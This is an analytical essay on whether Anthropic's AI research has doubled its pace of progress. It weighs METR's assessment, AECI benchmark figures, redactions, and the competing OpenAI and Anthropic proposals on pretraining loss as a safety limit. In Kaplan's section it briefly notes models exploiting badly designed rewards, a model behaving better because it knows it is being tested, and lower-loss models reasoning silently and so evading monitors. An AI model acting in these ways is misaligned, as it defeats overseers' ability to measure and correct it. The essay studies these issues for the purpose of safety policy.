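Treating METR's interval for AECI as a probability distribution gives a roughly 40% chance that the true factor exceeds 2. By the error-cost rule, a developer should then act if it considers a miss more than 1.5 times as bad as a false alarm. Most people would judge a miss to be that bad for a threshold that METR describes as an early warning. The choice between "less than two" and "roughly two" therefore matters for informing the public but shouldn't change what the company does.

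The interval reflects only part of the uncertainty, because it takes the choice of AI models and baseline as given. Anthropic has since published enough AECI values to show how much that choice matters:

| AI models compared | Gain | Time | Points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.5 | 8 months | 16 |
| Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 7.5 | 3 months | 30 |
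| Unreleased AI models of August and November 2026 | 10.5 | 3 months | 42 |

The pace is 1.9 times that of the first pair for the newer released AI models and 2.7 times for the unreleased ones. Slopes from two points are crude. METR's estimate uses many more AI models, but it also depends on the internal ones. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that including the internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

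Mowshowitz adds that, from the public AI models alone, one could argue for a single jump when Claude Mythos Preview arrived and no other change of pace. dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that a jump combined with a slope 1.63 times the old one also fits well. METR's current trend on that chart is about 29 points a year, which implies an earlier pace of about 15. A single 14-point jump on top of the old pace would also produce a gain of 29 points in one year, but the gain would return to 15 the next year. The policy's second condition requires a trend that seems likely to bring more acceleration, so a jump alone shouldn't count.

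The baseline is open to a similar objection. Epoch AI found that reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, brought a one-off improvement and then a trend two to three times as fast. Suppose Anthropic's AECI rose by 10 points a year before such a change and by 20 a year after it. The average is 15, so a new pace of 29 is 1.9 times the average but only 1.45 times the faster pace. If the faster period lasted three generations and AI contributed little to it, the policy requires comparing the new pace with 20. METR lists an unusually slow historical rate among the reasons its estimate might be too high.

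The lower figure of 1.4, from the AI models of all developers, raises a question of measurement invariance. METR offers two explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case part of the later rise isn't progress. Or Anthropic may tune its AI models to benchmarks less than other developers do, in which case the others' scores would be misleading. New tests that no developer had trained for might settle this, but more data of the same kind wouldn't.

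### What outsiders cannot check

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a warning that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was that the information could help other developers speed up. The gaps affect each part of the claim differently:

| Part of the claim | What is public | What Anthropic redacted |
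|---|---|---|
| Progress has doubled | AECI values and METR's estimates from them | Key intermediate measures and estimates of algorithmic progress |
| Automation is a main cause | METR's guess that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration | METR's main reasons for the guess |
| The trend will continue | Anthropic's statement that it expects so | Forecasts and details of bottlenecks |

The first part is the easiest to check, because an outsider can at least fit other lines to the same chart. The second depends on METR's judgement, which METR calls substantially uncertain. If progress is now twice as fast as the baseline and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, progress without AI's help would run at 1.2 times the baseline. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, but thinks that factors other than AI probably contributed in late 2025. Since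 the policy requires only a plausible case that automation is a substantial cause, a share well below 80% might be enough.

The third part matters most to the verdict, because Anthropic based its determination largely on what it expects. It is also the weakest part for an outsider, because Anthropic hasn't published a forecast to compare with the results later.

Anthropic has a serious reason for the redactions, because details of how to improve algorithms faster could spread the acceleration that the threshold is about. But the redactions mean the public has to trust the people who saw the evidence. According to Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its work, though AI companies give it access to their AI models and let it use them for free. METR disclosed that one team member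 had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that criticising redactions could affect its future access. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between capabilities and safety before METR had reached any conclusion.

Publishing the redacted evidence might not produce agreement. METR writes that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's researchers were also very unsure how to combine it.

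### Faster researchers and faster progress

Companies often report how much more productive AI makes their staff, but Anthropic warns in the policy that doubling researchers' productivity does not necessarily double the rate of progress.

Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who didn't work on the assessment, has estimated how far apart the two can be. She argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that Anthropic appears to have already crossed the threshold, and that its researchers must therefore be working several times as fast. In the policy's example, training compute still grows threefold a year, so algorithms have to improve 27-fold instead of threefold to reach 81-fold growth. That is three normal years of algorithmic progress in one, since 27 is 3 × 3 × 3.

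Finding better algorithms also takes computing power for experiments, which hasn't become more plentiful just because the researchers are faster. Cotra assumes that labour and experiments matter equally, so that the speed of algorithmic progress is proportional to the square root of each. Tripling that speed with the same experiments then takes 3², or 9, times as much labour. If AI makes researchers s times as fast, overall progress speeds up by

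(1 + √s) / 2

where the 1 stands for training compute, which grows as before.

| Researchers' speed, s | Overall rate of progress |
|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.2 times |
| 4 times | 1.5 times |
| 9 times | 2.0 times |
| 12 times | 2.2 times |

By varying the assumptions slightly, Cotra estimates that the speed-up needed is 4 to 9 at first, rising to perhaps 10 once researchers have used up the easier ideas. Anthropic's staff informally put their own speed-up at about 12. The agreement is encouraging, but both figures are rough, and it is only a convenient assumption that labour and experiments play equal roles.

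The formula at least shows why a productivity claim needs a careful definition. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* interprets a fourfold gain as staff doing everything four times as fast as normal, including meetings and thinking. The post calls such a gain very unlikely for the AI models of the time. Even a fourfold gain would raise the rate of progress by only 50% under Cotra's assumptions. Although output is easier to count, it is harder to interpret. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports eight times as many lines of code per engineer per day in the second quarter of 2026, but says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

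### Doubling needs equal units

To say that progress has doubled, one has to compare the size of two gains. The following invented index puts three AI models in the right order, and so does a rescaled version that leaves values up to 110 alone and counts each further point as three quarters of a point:

| | Original index | Rescaled index |
|---|---|---|
| AI model A, at the start | 100 | 100 |
| AI model B, one year later | 110 | 110 |
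| AI model C, two years later | 130 | 125 |
| Gain in the first year | 10 | 10 |
| Gain in the second year | 20 | 15 |
| Second gain relative to the first | 2.0 | 1.5 |

The threshold is met on one index but not on the other, although both rank the AI models in the same order. For most thresholds this wouldn't matter, because the developer could rescale the cut-off in the same way as the index. But a rate of progress depends on the distances between values, so it keeps its meaning only if the developer shifts the whole scale or stretches it evenly. Adding 10 to every value of the original index, or doubling every value, leaves the factor at 2.

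AECI's unit comes from the assumption that every test's score follows the same S-shaped curve as capability rises. But an analyst could stretch some parts of the capability scale more than others, adjust the curves to match, and get the same predicted scores. No amount of benchmark data can therefore show that the step from 110 to 120 is as large as the step from 120 to 130, so the factor calculated under this assumption could still be wrong.

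Anthropic defines its threshold in terms of time, as two years of progress in one year. This avoids the need for a scale with equal units only when a company is catching up. A company that goes in one year from the leader's 2023 level to the leader's 2025 level has made two years of progress at the leader's old pace, whichever scale is used. At the frontier, nobody has observed how long the same gains would have taken at the old pace. The analyst has to extrapolate the old trend, which again requires equal units. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), a pilot study of expert forecasts, has the same difficulty when it describes a threefold acceleration as a year that brings the equivalent of the previous three years' improvements.

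Effective computing power is a better unit because it has a meaning outside the index. It measures how much more computing the old algorithms would need to match the new result. Anthropic uses this unit in the policy's example, but it redacted the estimates of algorithmic progress needed to place the actual AI models on this scale.

If "aggregate capabilities" means a composite, the choice of weights can distort the result as much as the choice of units. Suppose coding and other skills both used to improve by 10 points a year, and coding now improves by 30 while the rest still improve by 10. With equal weights, the average rises by 20 points a year, double the old pace. If coding counts for only a quarter, the average rises by 15, or 1.5 times the old pace. This is a practical concern because METR's finding is limited to well-specified tasks, and METR considers the link to broader real-world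 ability uncertain.

A developer can't prove that its units are equal, but it can calculate the factor on several defensible scales and with several sets of weights. If the factor stays near 2 in every case, the choice of scale and weights matters little.

### The proposal to use pretraining loss

Later in November, OpenAI put forward a different measure, which comes from the first stage of training. In pretraining, a language model learns to predict text one piece at a time. Its loss on text it hasn't seen is

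loss = −(1/N) · Σ ln p_i

where N is the number of pieces and p_i the probability that the AI model gave to the piece that actually came next. An AI model that always gives the right piece a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 0.69, and one that always gives it 0.8 has a loss of 0.22. Perplexity is the same measure in another form, e to the power of the loss, so these two AI models have perplexities of 2 and 1.25.

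Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the losses of the company's models since GPT-3.5 and argued for using perplexity to compare developers and inform shared safety standards. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) describes a system in which each developer would adopt "common limits" based on loss and other measurements, and wouldn't cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a particular milestone.

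Loss is useful because it sums up a wide range of abilities in one number and doesn't saturate as benchmarks do. A developer can also measure it before reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which the model learns from rewards to solve problems and behave as intended. Benchmarks are getting less useful at just the wrong time, as Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a review of the abilities that matter for automating AI research.

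OpenAI's loss data showed an acceleration that the benchmarks had not. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the company's losses on a fixed set of its own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports that METR put the range at about 4 to 10 times and found no similar acceleration in OpenAI's ECI values. If loss were the scale for Anthropic's threshold, OpenAI would have more than doubled its rate of progress, whatever the cause.

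Loss has equal units in one sense, because equal drops save equal amounts of space when a computer uses the AI model to compress text. That doesn't make them equal steps in capability. Researchers usually describe loss as a floor, which no AI model can get below, plus a part that shrinks as effective computing power grows:

loss = floor + A / (effective computing power)^α

Suppose that loss falls from 0.90 to 0.88 in one year and to 0.84 in the next. By the logarithmic measure in Anthropic's policy, effective computing power grew 2.1 times as fast in the second year if the floor is 0, and 3.1 times as fast if the floor is 0.80. Nobody can observe the floor directly, so the factor is uncertain even when loss is measured very precisely.

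### Anthropic's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered on 4 December with his company's own losses. He called loss an excellent research tool but saw three drawbacks in using it as a limit, the first of which is that it misses everything an AI model learns from reinforcement learning. 机器之心 gives his figures:

| AI model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
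| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

Each company measures loss on its own code, so readers can compare the slopes of the two companies' curves but not the levels, as oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) notes. Among OpenAI's models, GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher on AECI, which is about a year and a half of progress at the earlier pace of 15 points a year. Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) attributes much of this gain to reinforcement learning. A loss limit of 0.90 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which is more capable.

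Loss is a causal indicator, because a better pretrained model is one cause of a more capable finished model. Reinforcement learning is another cause, and benchmark results are effects of both. Kaplan's examples are what one would expect when an analyst uses one cause to stand for all of them, and they are strong evidence against a limit based on loss alone. Loss may still be useful for prediction, since reinforcement learning may achieve more when it starts from a better pretrained model.

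The second drawback Kaplan raises is that a developer could make its pretraining loss look worse without harming its product, for example by changing how the learning rate declines at the end of pretraining or by adding other training objectives. To lower its AECI, a company would have to sell a worse model or lie about the scores, which an auditor could more easily discover. This argument is convincing for a binding limit but much weaker for a figure that a company only reports.

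The third drawback is that a limit on pretraining would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more dangerous because an AI model can learn to exploit badly designed rewards. His evidence is four AI models that went through the same later stages of training. Their scores for misaligned behaviour fell as the models got larger, from 3.19 for Claude Haiku 5.5, the smallest, to 3.10, 2.79 and then 2.67 for Fable 5.2, the largest. Four models would fall in this order by chance once in 24 times, so this is weak evidence at most. Kaplan acknowledges that Fable 5.2 was also the most aware of being tested, and it might have behaved better for that reason.

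Kaplan also concedes that, as OpenAI has found, AI models with a lower loss can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor. He thinks monitors will improve along with the models they watch, but gives no measurement to show that they will keep up.

Other objections apply even if developers report loss honestly. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI changed how it cuts text into pieces between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which may make its curve misleading. If a text has a total loss of 100, an AI model that cuts it into 120 pieces has an average loss of 0.83, while one that cuts it into 100 pieces has an average loss of 1.00, although both predict the text equally well. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead would remove this difference. Mowshowitz also quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a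 longtime writer on AI risk, as saying that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. This is a problem of criterion validity, and it is the most serious one for a safety limit, because a loss of 0.75 can't be interpreted until someone knows what an AI model can do at that level.

AECI has its own weaknesses. Anthropic tested its Claude models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's models in their public one, so the comparison between the two companies is uneven. METR also notes that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated. And a developer can calculate AECI only after training a model, which is late for a warning.

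### Using several measures

Kaplan proposes to keep loss as an early warning and to add a capability index measured after training, tests of whether AI models can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is accelerating AI research. Pachocki's proposal also allowed for other measurements, so the two companies disagree more about how much weight to give loss than about which measurements to include.

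A list still needs an aggregation rule. Averaging loss with AECI would let a poor result on one hide a strong result on the other. The any-pass rule fits better because better pretraining and more reinforcement learning are alternative routes to a capable AI model. With invented limits of 0.90 for loss and 140 for AECI, GPT-4o would cross neither, GPT-4.5 would cross the loss limit, and o1 and o3 would cross the AECI limit. The GPT-4.5 result might be a false alarm, or it might be a warning of what the same pretrained model could do after more reinforcement learning.

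Evaluators can also check several measures against one another. Anthropic's loss fell by about 0.020 a year between Claude 1 in March 2023 and Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. From then until November, the lowest loss of any released AI model fell at about 0.022 a year, or about 0.043 a year if unreleased models are included. So the pace of pretraining roughly doubled if internal AI models are counted but barely changed if they aren't, much as counting them raised METR's estimate on AECI. Both calculations are crude and rely on single AI models, but the agreement between the measures suggests that outside evaluators need access to internal AI models whichever measure they prefer. Both companies have committed to hosting independent evaluators who would have that access.

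The same data can be used to test Anthropic's determination. Anthropic's best internal AI model scored 186.3 on AECI in November 2026. If progress continues at 29 points a year, its best model in May 2027 should score about 201. At the old pace of 15 points a year, it should score about 194. Two versions of one AI model can differ by nearly 2 points, so a 7-point gap should be visible. Anthropic could make the test fair by publishing its own forecast now and keeping the benchmarks and their difficulties fixed until May 2027.
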